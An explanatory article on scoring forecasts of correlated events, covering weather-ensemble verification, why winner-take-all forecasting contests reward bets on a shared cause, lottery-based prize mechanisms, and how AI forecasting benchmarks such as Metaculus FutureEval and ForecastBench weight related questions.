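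The Schaake shuffle takes its order from past observations instead. The forecaster picks as many past dates as there are scenarios, often from the same time of year, and ranks those dates by rainfall at each gauge. If the second date was the wettest at both gauges, the second scenario gets the largest value at each. This works even if the raw ensemble represents local weather badly, but it reproduces a typical pattern of dependence, which may be wrong for a given day. Ensemble copula coupling responds to the day's weather but keeps any errors in the model's patterns.

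### Rank histograms for winds

*Verification*, a chapter on assessing ensemble forecasts, separates diagnostic checks of calibration from scores. The usual diagnostic for one quantity is the rank histogram. An ensemble of eight members divides the possible values into nine intervals. If the observation behaves like another member, it falls into each interval a ninth of the time, and a histogram of its ranks is flat. If the members are too close together, the observation falls outside their range too often, and the histogram is U-shaped.

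Vectors have no natural order from smallest to largest. In 2008 Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues proposed a workaround and applied it to forecasts of surface winds in the Pacific Northwest from an eight-member ensemble at the University of Washington. They represented each wind by two numbers, its east–west and north–south speeds.

For each vector, including the observation, their method counts how many vectors in the whole set are no larger in either component. The count includes the vector itself. If the three members are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 5), and the observed wind is (2, 3), the members' counts are 1, 1 and 4, and the observation's count is 2. Two of the four counts are lower than the observation's, so the observation has rank 3 out of 4. The method breaks ties at random.

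Over many occasions, these ranks should also form a flat histogram. The Washington ensemble was too narrow, so the observed winds had extreme ranks too often. Gneiting and colleagues also compared the ensemble with other kinds of forecast using the energy score, which measures how close the scenarios come to the outcome.

The multivariate histogram can reveal errors that separate histograms miss. Suppose rain at two gauges always has the same rank in its local distribution, but a large ensemble treats the gauges as independent. Both single-gauge histograms are flat. In the multivariate histogram, the lowest tenth of ranks contains 14% of the observations, the highest tenth 23% and the middle tenths about 7% each. An ensemble with the right correlation but too little spread can also produce this kind of U shape, so an evaluator needs the single-gauge histograms to tell the two errors apart.

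The method works poorly with many components. For ten independent quantities, the chance that one vector is below another in all ten is 1 in 1,024. Almost every vector then gets a count of 1, so random tie-breaking decides the ranks and the histogram looks flat even if the forecast is bad. Averaging a vector's ranks over the components avoids most of these ties.

### A machine-learning model that trains on single places

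Since about 2023, machine-learning systems have matched and then beaten the best physics-based forecasts on many measures. They learn from decades of past weather instead of solving equations for the atmosphere, so they also have to learn any dependence between places in their scenarios.

GenCast, from Google DeepMind, learned the joint distribution directly by training to generate whole weather maps. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained its successor, FGN, only on marginal scores, minimising the CRPS, the usual score for a single quantity, averaged over all places and variables. They acknowledge that this guarantees nothing about the joint forecast, because a separate model for each location could do perfectly on this measure and have no spatial correlation.

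FGN's design rules out that solution. For each six-hour step of a scenario, the program draws 32 random numbers and feeds the same 32 into the network everywhere on the globe. Within each trained network, these numbers are the only source of randomness for about 87 million output values. Changing one of them shifts the forecast weather in many places at once, so the places can't vary independently. Alet and colleagues speculate that the easiest way to get all the marginal forecasts right under this constraint is to learn how the output values depend on each other.

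"Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals" tests the weather model FGN on the weather of 2023, with 56 scenarios per forecast from four separately trained networks. To test dependence between places, it scores each scenario's average and maximum over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across. To test dependence between variables, it scores wind speed, computed from its two components, and the difference in height between two pressure levels.

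| Quantity scored | Average improvement in CRPS over GenCast |
|---|---|
| Single places and variables | 6.5% |
| Area averages | 8.7% |
| Area maxima | 7.5% |
| Wind speed | 4.8% |
| Difference in height | 7.8% |

Averages over large areas test a forecast's dependence assumptions much more strictly than averages over small ones. Suppose that values at different places are normally distributed with a pairwise correlation of 0.8, and a forecast has the right marginals but assumes independence. Its expected CRPS for the average is 2% worse than the correct forecast's when the average covers two places, and 31% worse when it covers a hundred.

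FGN clearly learned dependence between places, since a forecast without it would have failed badly on the larger areas. The table doesn't show that FGN represents this dependence better than GenCast, because more accurate forecasts for single places also improve forecasts of averages. Shuffling each model's scenarios separately at every place would help separate the two effects. Alet and colleagues report that FGN did better on area averages in 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height, lead time and area size. Geer found few independent results among such scores, so this is much weaker evidence than thousands of separate wins would be.

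Tropical cyclones provide a more practical test of spatial structure, because a cyclone is a pattern of wind and pressure over many places and could not be tracked in a scenario without that structure. At lead times of three to five and a half days, FGN's average track was about as accurate as GenCast's at a lead time one day shorter. Part of the gain came from FGN's shorter time steps, which make storms easier to follow, but a version of FGN with GenCast's 12-hour steps still did better than GenCast from two days ahead onwards.

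The researchers also calculated the value of the track forecasts to someone deciding whether to pay for protection against a storm. FGN's forecasts were more valuable for almost all ratios of the cost of protection to the potential loss.

A last check compared how much the forecasts and the real weather vary at each length scale. Blurry forecasts vary too little at small scales. FGN mostly matched the real weather, but some of its humidity maps had faint honeycomb patterns that followed the network's internal mesh. Alet and colleagues suggest that using 32 random numbers may constrain the output slightly too much and create false correlations between neighbouring points. This check measures realism rather than skill, since a map of last year's weather would pass it.

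One version of FGN, trained to test whether model size explained the results, had GenCast's capacity and time step, a single network, and no training on longer sequences. It still beat GenCast on more than 90% of the single-place scores and generally did better on the joint tests.

### What carries over to human events

Hamill's method is easy to apply outside weather forecasting. An evaluator can resample whole election nights when testing election forecasts, or whole crises when testing forecasts of wars or markets. Geer's experiment with identical models can also be adapted by running one AI forecaster twice with different random seeds, which shows how large a gap in scores the forecaster's own randomness can produce. It can't show how much of a gap between two different forecasters comes from luck in the events, because both runs face the same outcomes.

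Election forecasts can also be scored on a useful aggregate, the number of seats a party wins, just as weather forecasts are scored on rain over a basin. Corrections for serial correlation are already used in economics. *Asymptotic Variance of Brier (Skill) Score in the Presence of Serial Correlation* (2015) derives standard errors for the scores of probability forecasts made in sequence and finds, in a macroeconomic application, that conventional standard errors don't capture the real uncertainty.

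Repeated forecasts are much harder to collect for elections than for weather. ECMWF can collect 424 forecasts in seven months, whereas 424 presidential elections would take almost 1,700 years. Weather services can also run a new model on decades of archived weather without giving it the outcomes. A language model's training data may include the results of past elections, so testing it on old questions can measure recall instead of forecasting skill.

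The archive would be less useful for human events in any case. The physics of the atmosphere is the same in every decade, so the Schaake shuffle can use rainfall records from 1990 to arrange a forecast for tomorrow. But the correlations between American states change as parties win new groups of voters and pollsters change their methods. Forecasters also have no equations for voters that would generate these correlations, which is why Silver and Gelman could disagree so sharply about New Jersey and Alaska.

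## Why prizes for first place reward bets on a shared cause

Proper scores such as the Brier score reward honesty only if forecasters want the best expected score. In a contest with a prize for first place, they want to finish first, and an honest forecast may not give them the best chance. When many questions depend on one shared cause, forecasters can often improve their chance of winning by guessing how that cause will turn out and answering every question as if the guess were certain.

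### Honesty and rank

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one question and two forecasters. The first thinks the event has an 80% chance and the second thinks 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first reports 95% instead, they win whenever the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance. The exaggeration worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.15², or 0.0225.

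Choosing a different proper score doesn't solve the problem. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honest reporting strictly the best strategy for every possible belief unless it picks the winner partly at random. In 2007, Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed a game in which two forecasters each receive a proper score, plus a bonus for scoring better than the other. Witkowski and colleagues summarise the result as showing that forecasters who care about rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

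Sometimes the incentive goes the other way. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that the best forecaster in a contest can gain by giving more moderate probabilities than they believe, however many events there are. This contradicts a common belief that contestants become roughly honest once there are enough events. But two contestants will be roughly honest if they are uncertain enough about the events and about which contestant is better.

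### The hidden coin

Paleka and colleagues give an example of how a shared cause affects such contests. Someone tosses a fair coin that the forecasters never see. If it lands heads, every question has a 2/3 chance of resolving "yes", and if it lands tails, every question has a 1/3 chance. Once the coin has landed, the questions are independent. An honest forecaster who knows all this says 1/2 every time. One rival bets on heads by always saying 2/3, and another bets on tails by always saying 1/3. These are their expected log scores per question:

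| Answer to every question | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score, but whichever way the coin lands, one of the rivals has a better expected score. The honest forecaster finishes first only if the share of "yes" outcomes falls between 41.5% and 58.5%. The next table compares the chance of this with what it would be if every question were an independent 50% event.

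| Questions | Honest forecaster finishes first, independent questions | Honest forecaster finishes first, hidden coin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 14% |
| 50 | 80% | 13% |
| 100 | 91% | 4% |
| 200 | 98% | 0.7% |

Both columns have the same forecasts and the same probability for each single event. With the hidden coin, any two outcomes have a correlation of only 1/9, but that is enough to reverse the effect of adding questions. A fourth contestant who also believes 1/2 but cares only about the prize should copy one of the two bettors. With many questions, the copier will tie for first in about half the contests and so win about a quarter of them.

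Scoring joint forecasts would narrow the gap between the honest forecaster and the winner without changing who wins. The honest joint forecast is the average of the two bettors' joint forecasts, because it gives equal weight to the two ways the coin can land. It therefore gives the actual combination of outcomes at least half the probability that the better bettor gives it, which puts the honest forecaster at most 0.69 behind in total log score, compared with an expected 5.7 when 100 questions are scored separately. But an average of the two bettors' forecasts can never beat both of them.

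### What successful contestants say

In early 2022, 508 people gave probabilities on 71 yes-or-no questions about the coming year for a contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In the blog's *who predicted 2022* (2023), the winner, Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, said he had tried to maximise his chance of winning. He thought other contestants were underrating the risk that Russia would invade Ukraine, and that an invasion would also affect inflation and asset prices. He therefore gave higher probabilities on those questions than he would have in isolation, "since last place was no worse than second". He believed he would have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia had not invaded.

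Suppose a forecaster thinks an invasion has a 60% chance of happening, and that high inflation has an 80% chance if it happens and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The honest probability of high inflation is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%. A forecaster betting on the invasion reports 80% instead. If the invasion happens, the bet improves the expected Brier score from 0.20 to 0.16, and if it doesn't, the bet worsens it from 0.30 to 0.46. On average, the bet worsens the score by 0.04 per question, but with ten such questions, all ten bets tend to succeed together.

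Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth, wrote in his entry that he was being overconfident to improve his chance of winning. The entry form had told contestants that they could gain nothing by being dishonest. Witkowski and colleagues quote a similar account from Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the machine-learning site Kaggle to predict a US college basketball tournament. Landgraf modelled the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

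These accounts show that some skilled contestants play to win, but not how common this is or how much it helps. Kupyn was also right about Ukraine, so he didn't win by strategy alone. Nobody asks contestants who bet on the wrong cause about their methods, because they finish near the bottom.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 rivals on five unrelated questions. The forecaster had a 13.5% chance of finishing in the top three with honest answers, and a 17.3% chance after distorting two of them. The gain from distorting a single answer became much smaller after about ten questions. But if the questions share a cause, a contestant can distort all the answers in the same direction, and adding more questions of the same kind doesn't remove the advantage.

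### Lucky winners

Contestants can win in the same way without any strategy. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated 300 contestants answering 100 independent questions. Their probabilities were wrong by different amounts, with typical errors ranging evenly from 0 to 0.3. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won. The best contestants gave almost the same answers and got almost the same scores, while a few of the many less accurate ones made errors that happened to move their probabilities closer to the outcomes. Accuracy helped more in simulations where even the best contestants made substantial errors.

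Aldous acknowledges that real contestants' errors are not independent, because people who rely on the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction. When questions share a cause, such consistent errors can help a contestant win. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calculates that a forecaster whose probabilities are off by 10% has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. In the hidden-coin example, though, someone who always says 0.6 beats the honest forecaster about half the time, whether there are 100 questions or 400. A contestant who randomly says 0.6 or 0.4 on each question gains nothing from the coin, because those errors are not all in the same direction.

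If everyone plays only to win, the forecasts can become extreme. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies contests in which all forecasters hold the same belief. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no contestant can gain by deviating alone. In equilibrium, with enough contestants, everyone gives each event a probability of 0 or 1. The share of contestants who choose each combination of outcomes approaches the probability of that combination.

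If two events each have a 50% chance and have the same outcome 80% of the time, about 40% of contestants would predict that both happen, 40% that neither does, and 10% each of the two mixed results. The organiser could recover the correct joint forecast from the share of contestants making each prediction, but the winner would only be someone who had guessed right. These shares can match the probabilities closely only if contestants greatly outnumber the possible combinations of outcomes, which is realistic for a few events but not for a hundred.

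### Do language models make these bets?

Paleka and colleagues show that a benchmark could reward bets on a shared cause, but they say it is unclear whether language models make such bets, partly because the models' answers are not very consistent with each other.

Choosing the model with the top score rewards bets on a shared cause even when the bets aren't deliberate. Suppose a developer tests twenty versions of a model on questions that depend on one election, then releases the version with the best score. That choice favours versions that happened to lean towards the winning candidate, and the best score exaggerates how well the released version will do next time.

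Evaluators could look for such bets by asking a model for the probability that each candidate wins and the probability of some policy under each winner. If the model gives the candidates even chances, and gives the policy an 80% chance under one and 30% under the other, its overall probability for the policy should be 55%. If it gives nearly 80% instead, and its forecasts on dozens of other questions are also shifted towards what would happen if the same candidate won, it is in effect betting on the election.

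### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery called ELF. It picks one question at random and gives forecaster i this chance of winning the prize:

(1/n) × (1 + sᵢ − average of the other forecasters' scores),

where n is the number of forecasters and sᵢ is 1 minus the Brier score on that question. Each forecaster's chance of winning rises in a straight line with a proper score, so honesty is the best policy however the questions are correlated. In the hidden-coin example, the honest forecaster wins 34.3% of the time and each bettor 32.9%. The weakness of ELF is that it barely favours skill. Among 100 forecasters, one whose Brier score is 0.1 better than the average of the others has a 1.1% chance of winning instead of 1%.

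In their paper on correlated events, Frongillo and colleagues analyse a lottery that can favour skill much more strongly. The multiplicative weights mechanism gives forecaster i a chance of winning equal to

exp(ηSᵢ) / [exp(ηS₁) + … + exp(ηSₙ)],

where Sᵢ is the forecaster's total score over all questions, again counting 1 minus the Brier score for each, and η is a small positive number. A larger η favours high scores more strongly. When η is small, one question hardly changes anyone's weight, so the chance of winning is almost a straight-line function of the score on that question, and contestants have little reason to distort their answers. But related questions can all move the weights in the same direction, so η has to be smaller when questions are correlated.

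Frongillo and colleagues define block correlation using two numbers, b and c. Each event has a block of at most b events, including itself, and may depend in any way on the others in that block. Learning the outcomes of all the events outside the block must change the event's probability by less than c. For local elections in the United States, for example, each state could be a block, and c would limit the effect of national swings.

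The guarantee concerns a contest with n forecasters. With probability at least 1 − δ, the lottery picks someone whose expected Brier score, based on true beliefs, is within ε of the best forecaster's, provided that c is at most ε/20 and the number of questions is at least

400 b² ln(8n/δ) / ε².

With 100 forecasters, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 387,000 questions when b = 1. The number grows with the square of the block size, so it rises to 1.5 million for blocks of two and 39 million for blocks of ten. The constant 400 comes from the 2023 preprint. The abstract of the version Frongillo and colleagues published in 2025 gives the same growth with b², log n and 1/ε².

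No organiser could write that many questions, and an error of 0.1 is far larger than the gaps between the Claude models that Li and colleagues compared. Reducing ε to 0.01 would multiply the number of questions by 100. If all contestants were honest and the questions were independent, a standard bound shows that picking the top scorer after about 1,700 questions would give a forecaster within 0.1 of the best. The lottery needs so many more partly because the proof sets η at 0.00125 when b = 1. At that value, a forecaster with a perfect score after 100 questions would have only a 53% chance of beating a single rival with the worst possible score.

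The formula gives a number of questions that is always enough, but fewer may work. Frongillo and colleagues note that the bound on chance variation behind it may be too large by a factor of √b. If so, the number of questions might need to grow only in proportion to b. The formula is more useful for comparing designs than for setting the size of a contest. Going from 100 to 1,000 contestants raises the requirement by 24%, while doubling the block size quadruples it, so an organiser should worry more about related questions than about the number of contestants.

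### Correlation that defeats every contest

The limit on c is strict. With ε = 0.1, outcomes outside an event's block may change its probability by at most half a percentage point. In the hidden-coin example, the other outcomes can reveal the coin and move a question's probability from 1/2 to 2/3. For seven evenly balanced swing states with a latent correlation of 0.5, a party that has won six has an 87.5% chance of winning the seventh. Such states must go into one block, and if nearly all the questions are in one block, the formula cannot be satisfied.

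A better-designed contest can't solve this problem, because a thousand perfectly correlated events provide only as much information as one, and a single result can't reliably identify the best forecaster.

The effect is less obvious with a shared random bias, because the outcomes still vary. Take again the events that share a hidden probability of either 1/4 or 3/4. If it is 3/4, the outcomes look exactly like those of independent events whose chance was always 3/4. For those independent events, the forecaster who says 3/4 should win a good contest. The organiser can't tell the two cases apart from the forecasts and outcomes, so that forecaster will also win when the events share a hidden probability of 3/4. By the same argument, the forecaster who says 1/4 will win when the hidden probability is 1/4. The honest forecaster will therefore almost never win here if the contest works well for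 independent events.

This assumes that nobody could have known the hidden probability. Frongillo and colleagues point out that a forecaster who says 3/4 may have real information, and then it is correct to choose that person. A single set of outcomes isn't enough to tell whether the forecaster knew about the shared cause or made a lucky guess about it.

### Simpler remedies

Organisers have been reluctant to choose winners by lottery, and Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) knew of no meaningful competition that had used either lottery. In *WOMAC*, they propose scoring each forecaster against a combination of the other forecasters' answers, chosen to fit the actual outcomes. This reduces the effect of luck in single outcomes without a lottery. However, their analysis assumes that the questions are independent. In the hidden-coin example, the combination that fits best would be close to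 2/3 or 1/3, so the method would probably favour the same bettor as before.

The simplest remedy is to pay everyone according to their score. Honest answers then bring the highest expected payment, even if the questions are correlated. However, the organiser can't know the total cost in advance, a drawback Sempere and Lawsen mention for a related scheme. Paying by the difference between a forecaster's score and the average of the others' scores keeps the total fixed. With a $10,000 pool and 100 contestants, each could receive $100 × (1 + that difference), and the payments would always add up to $10,000. But dividing the pool in proportion to scores would bring back the incentive to distort forecasts, because the total score depends on the outcomes.

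Such payments may differ too little to motivate much work. A forecaster whose Brier score is 0.1 better than the others' average would earn $110, and one who copies the crowd would earn about $100. If contestants care more about a public ranking than the money, they will still try to finish first, so Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous.

Another option is to give a prize to everyone who reaches a fixed score. Contestants then have no reason to differ from their rivals, but they may still have a reason to gamble. In the hidden-coin example, the honest forecaster's average log score is always −0.693. If the prize requires −0.70 or better, the honest forecaster always wins it, while a bettor with many questions wins it about half the time. If it requires −0.68, the honest forecaster never wins it, and the bettor still wins about half the time. An organiser would have to set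 the threshold slightly below what a good honest forecaster will score. That score is hard to predict because it depends on how difficult the questions turn out to be.

The separate test periods that Paleka and colleagues recommend also make these bets less likely to succeed, but only if each period has its own forecast date. Forecasts made in September 2024 would all depend on that November's presidential election, whether the questions resolved in 2025 or 2026. A second set made after the election would not involve a bet on its result.

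Suppose each of ten periods has its own hidden coin and a very large number of questions. A forecaster who always says 2/3 needs at least eight heads to beat the honest forecaster's total, and one who always says 1/3 needs at least eight tails. The honest forecaster beats both of them 89% of the time, whereas with a single period that would almost never happen. But if the rivals are 100 contestants who each guess every coin separately at random, at least one will almost certainly guess eight or more correctly, and the honest forecaster will finish first less than 1% of the time. Giving related questions less weight, as Metaculus does, reduces the reward for each correct guess but doesn't remove it.

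Scoring periods separately also shows how much each forecaster's results vary. In this example, a bettor's average log score is about −0.64 in some periods and −0.87 in others, while the honest forecaster gets −0.69 every time. Paleka and colleagues compare this to finance, where investors judge a fund by its risk as well as its average return. Evaluators can make gambling visible by publishing the score for each period, even if a lucky gambler has the best total.

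## How AI forecasting tournaments handle related questions

Several organisations run ongoing contests in which AI systems forecast real events, and all of them ask related questions. Metaculus has the most explicit policy, giving some related questions less weight. ForecastBench adjusts for each question's difficulty but not for dependence between questions. By default, Prophet Arena's code treats each betting market as separate evidence, even when several markets concern the same event.

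### The Metaculus weights

Metaculus holds tournaments for forecasting bots and pays a team of ten expert human forecasters, the Pros, to answer some of the same questions. In autumn 2024 Metaculus proposed weights for related questions. Its main example was a group of 15 questions about which countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox before 2025. Either the virus would spread and many countries would report cases, or it would stay contained and most would report none. The group is therefore worth more than one question but far less than 15.

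The proposal sets the weights as follows:

- An unrelated question has a weight of 1.
- A repeated question has a weight of 1/2 the second time, 1/3 the third time, 1/4 the fourth time, and so on. Repeats also deserve less weight because bots can copy the forecasts that others made the first time.
- In a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a quantity will exceed 0, 1 or 2, each has a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1).
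- For questions that are merely similar, such as two candidates' approval ratings a month apart, the organisers use their judgment.

About 40% of the questions in the 2024 tournament had a weight of 1, and the rest had weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

Metaculus compares a bot with the Pros using a head-to-head score. For a yes-or-no question, this is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bot's probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability. Metaculus then runs a weighted t-test on the scores. If the questions' weights sum to W, the standard error is the weighted standard deviation divided by √W, and the test has W − 1 degrees of freedom. As a check, Metaculus also runs a weighted bootstrap, which draws W questions with probability proportional to their weights.

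### The correlation that the formula assumes

This standard error is exactly right if the scores have equal variance, the groups are independent of each other, and each question's weight is 1 divided by its group's design effect. Those are also the weights that make the average most precise. A group's total weight should therefore equal its effective sample size, N/[1 + (N − 1)r]. Solving for r gives the correlation that Metaculus's formula implies:

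r = [(N + 1)/log₂(N + 1) − 1] / (N − 1).

A simple case provides a check on the result. Suppose N thresholds divide the possible values of a quantity into N + 1 equally likely ranges, and one forecaster's log-odds are higher than another's by the same amount at every threshold. The difference between their total scores then depends only on how many thresholds the outcome exceeds. The design effect is (N + 1)/2, the same as for a constant correlation of 0.5. The last column of the table shows the effective sample size in this case.

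| Questions in group | Weight of each | Total weight | Implied correlation | Effective size, evenly spaced thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 0.30 | 1.71 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.93 | 0.16 | 1.97 |

The formula gives too little weight to pairs of questions, the right weight to groups of three and too much to larger groups. A set of thresholds on one number can never be equivalent to more than two independent questions, but the formula adds the weight of about one more question each time the group doubles in size. This did little harm in 2024 because the largest group had six questions.

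Metaculus also applies the formula to 64 questions about which team will win a basketball championship. Exactly one can resolve "yes", so their outcomes are slightly negatively correlated (−1/63 if the teams are equally strong). By the effective sample size formula, these questions need no discount, although one championship isn't 64 separate tests of a forecaster's knowledge.

Repeated questions lose less weight than questions about two thresholds on one number, which seems odd unless the world has changed a good deal between the two askings. A question asked twice gets a total weight of 1.5, which is right if the two scores have a correlation of 0.25.

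For the 15 mpox questions, the formula would give a total weight of 3.75, which implies a correlation of 0.21. If the correlation were 0.5, the group would be equivalent to only 1.9 independent questions.

### What the weights did, and what they can't do

Applying the weights to the leaderboard of 22 September 2024 changed some bots' ranks substantially. One of Metaculus's own bots, which ran GPT-4o with a single prompt, rose from 13th to 6th. It had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms, which together now counted as 1.5 questions. A bot called RyansAGI fell from 18th to 36th even though it had answered more than 100 questions.

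Metaculus takes these moves as a sign of how noisy the rankings are. The moves don't show that the weighted ranking is more accurate, because weights change what the average measures as well as how precise it is. If the GPT-4o bot really is bad at forecasting geomagnetic storms, reweighting the questions doesn't make it any better at them.

Fixed weights also can't suit every pair of forecasters. If one bot is more pessimistic than the other about every country, the mpox questions should get less weight than if the bots only disagree about which countries will be hit.

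Weights also do not account for a shock that affects questions in more than one group, such as a surprise in a presidential campaign. Metaculus acknowledges that its method does not capture the full covariance between questions.

The weighted bootstrap can't reveal this problem, because it also treats questions as independent after weighting. Metaculus found it reassuring that the two methods gave similar results, but both assume independence, which is the assumption that most needs checking. The results also differed somewhat. For one bot, the t-test gave an interval of −14 to 28 and the bootstrap gave −8 to 20. Metaculus concluded that the t-test is more cautious, but with several dozen questions the two methods should have nearly the same standard error by construction, so the gap probably comes from some difference in the calculations.

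### Pros against bots

Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reports on the January to April 2026 season of the tournament series, now called FutureEval. A team of the ten best bots had an average head-to-head score of −1.25 against the Pros over 99 questions, with a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −1.25 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 1% lower than the Pros did. In the second quarter of 2025, the score was −20.03, which corresponds to a probability about 18% lower.

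Metaculus gave weights below 1 only to some of the 198 questions that the Pros didn't answer. Those weights helped choose the bot team, but the same ten bots would have qualified without them. The 99 questions behind the main result all had full weight, so its confidence interval comes from an ordinary t-test that treats them as independent.

This is less of a problem for related groups than it may seem, because the Pros' questions were a random sample of about a third of the tournament, so a group of three would contribute only one question on average. Even if every question in the tournament belonged to a group of three with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect in the Pros' sample would be only about 1.33, and the interval would run from −5.4 to 2.9.

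Shocks that reach many topics matter more. This table shows the interval for different average correlations between the score differences on all pairs of questions:

| Average correlation | Effective number of questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 50 | −6.3 to 3.8 |
| 0.02 | 33 | −7.5 to 5.0 |
| 0.05 | 17 | −10.0 to 7.5 |

A correlation of 0.02 would be undetectable in a season's data, but it would still leave open the possibility that the Pros are better by 7 points.

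Widening the intervals doesn't change the conclusion for spring 2026, when the two teams already could not be distinguished. It matters more for the earlier seasons, when the Pros seemed to win. The last column shows how large the design effect would have to be for each interval to include zero.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Design effect needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 1.1 |
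| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | includes zero already |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 2.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 5.4 |

The Pros' win in the third quarter of 2024 is fragile, but their win in the second quarter of 2025 would remain statistically significant even if the questions were substantially correlated. The bots' improvement since then would also remain significant with a design effect of up to about 4 in both seasons. A change in the mix of question types explains little of that improvement. If the 2025 scores that Metaculus reported for each type are reweighted to the 2026 mix, their average changes only from −20.0 to −18.7.

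The way Metaculus picks its bot team can reward luck on the questions used to compare bots with the Pros. Metaculus tries to prevent this by picking the ten bots by their scores on questions that the Pros didn't answer, but both sets of questions come from the same weeks, so luck on one can carry over to the other. If the oil price rises unexpectedly and affects questions in both sets, bots that happened to expect the rise are more likely to make the team and then do well against the Pros. The Pros qualified in earlier periods, so they get no such help. Picking the bots on the previous season's results would avoid this, although makers keep changing their bots.

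Metaculus does acknowledge dependence elsewhere in the same report, where it compares the standard versions of eight models with versions that use more reasoning. The version with more reasoning won all eight comparisons. The chance of that would be 0.4% if the comparisons were independent coin flips, but Metaculus notes that they are not fully independent because all eight used the same questions.

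The latest report, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), appeared on 1 December 2026 and gives the bot team a score of −0.26 (two-sided p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about ±6 points before allowing for correlation. The change since spring was not significant either (p = 0.784). Pros took six of the top ten places in the individual ranking, down from nine.

### How ForecastBench scores its questions

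ForecastBench now releases a round of questions every two weeks. Its market questions come from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. A program generates the dataset questions by filling templates with series from databases of share prices, economic statistics, armed conflicts and Wikipedia pages.

Templates make questions easy to write and resolve, but they also make the questions similar. If a template is used to generate questions about whether different companies' share prices will be higher on a certain date than they are today, a market-wide fall will push dozens of answers towards "no".

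Each dataset question can also have up to eight resolution dates, and the results at different dates overlap. If a share price moves like a random walk, the answers to "Is it higher after 90 days?" and "Is it higher after 180 days?" have a correlation of 0.5.

At first the benchmark ranked forecasters by their plain Brier scores. Bastani and colleagues explain that they introduced a difficulty adjustment to compare forecasters who had answered different questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

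adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

On the main leaderboard, a market question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. A dataset question's difficulty comes from a two-way fixed effects model, in which each score is the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect.

Apart from the constant, the adjusted score on a market question is therefore the forecaster's score minus the market's. This subtraction removes the effect of surprises that hurt everyone equally, but not the effect of a forecaster's own leanings. A model that is more optimistic than the others about shares will still get good adjusted scores on all the share questions in a rising market.

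In March 2026 the leaderboard switched to the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √(mean adjusted score)), so higher is better. A reader pointed out that, with the square root, reporting the probabilities you believe no longer guarantees the best expected score. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, agreed but said the ranking is unaffected.

That is true of the ranking, because the square root preserves the order of the mean scores, but it isn't true of expected scores, and correlation makes the problem worse. With many independent questions, the mean score hardly varies, so honesty remains nearly optimal. Suppose instead that twenty questions will all resolve the same way, with a 70% chance of "yes", and that there is no difficulty adjustment. An honest forecaster gets an index of 70 if the answer is "yes" and 30 if it is "no", or 58 on average. A forecaster who says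 100% every time gets 100 or 0, or 70 on average. Adding more questions of the same kind would not reduce the reward for exaggerating.

The index also can't be compared across dates. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although they had made no new forecasts. The average difficulty of the whole pool had risen, which changed everyone's index.

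### The claim of parity with superforecasters

Early in 2026, the superforecasters still led the best language models by 0.017 in adjusted Brier score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated the trend and projected that the models would catch up in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

AI models had probably matched superforecasters by July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from Cassi AI led the models, and a one-sided test comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before. The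 institute warned that many of the intervals overlap, and that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time.

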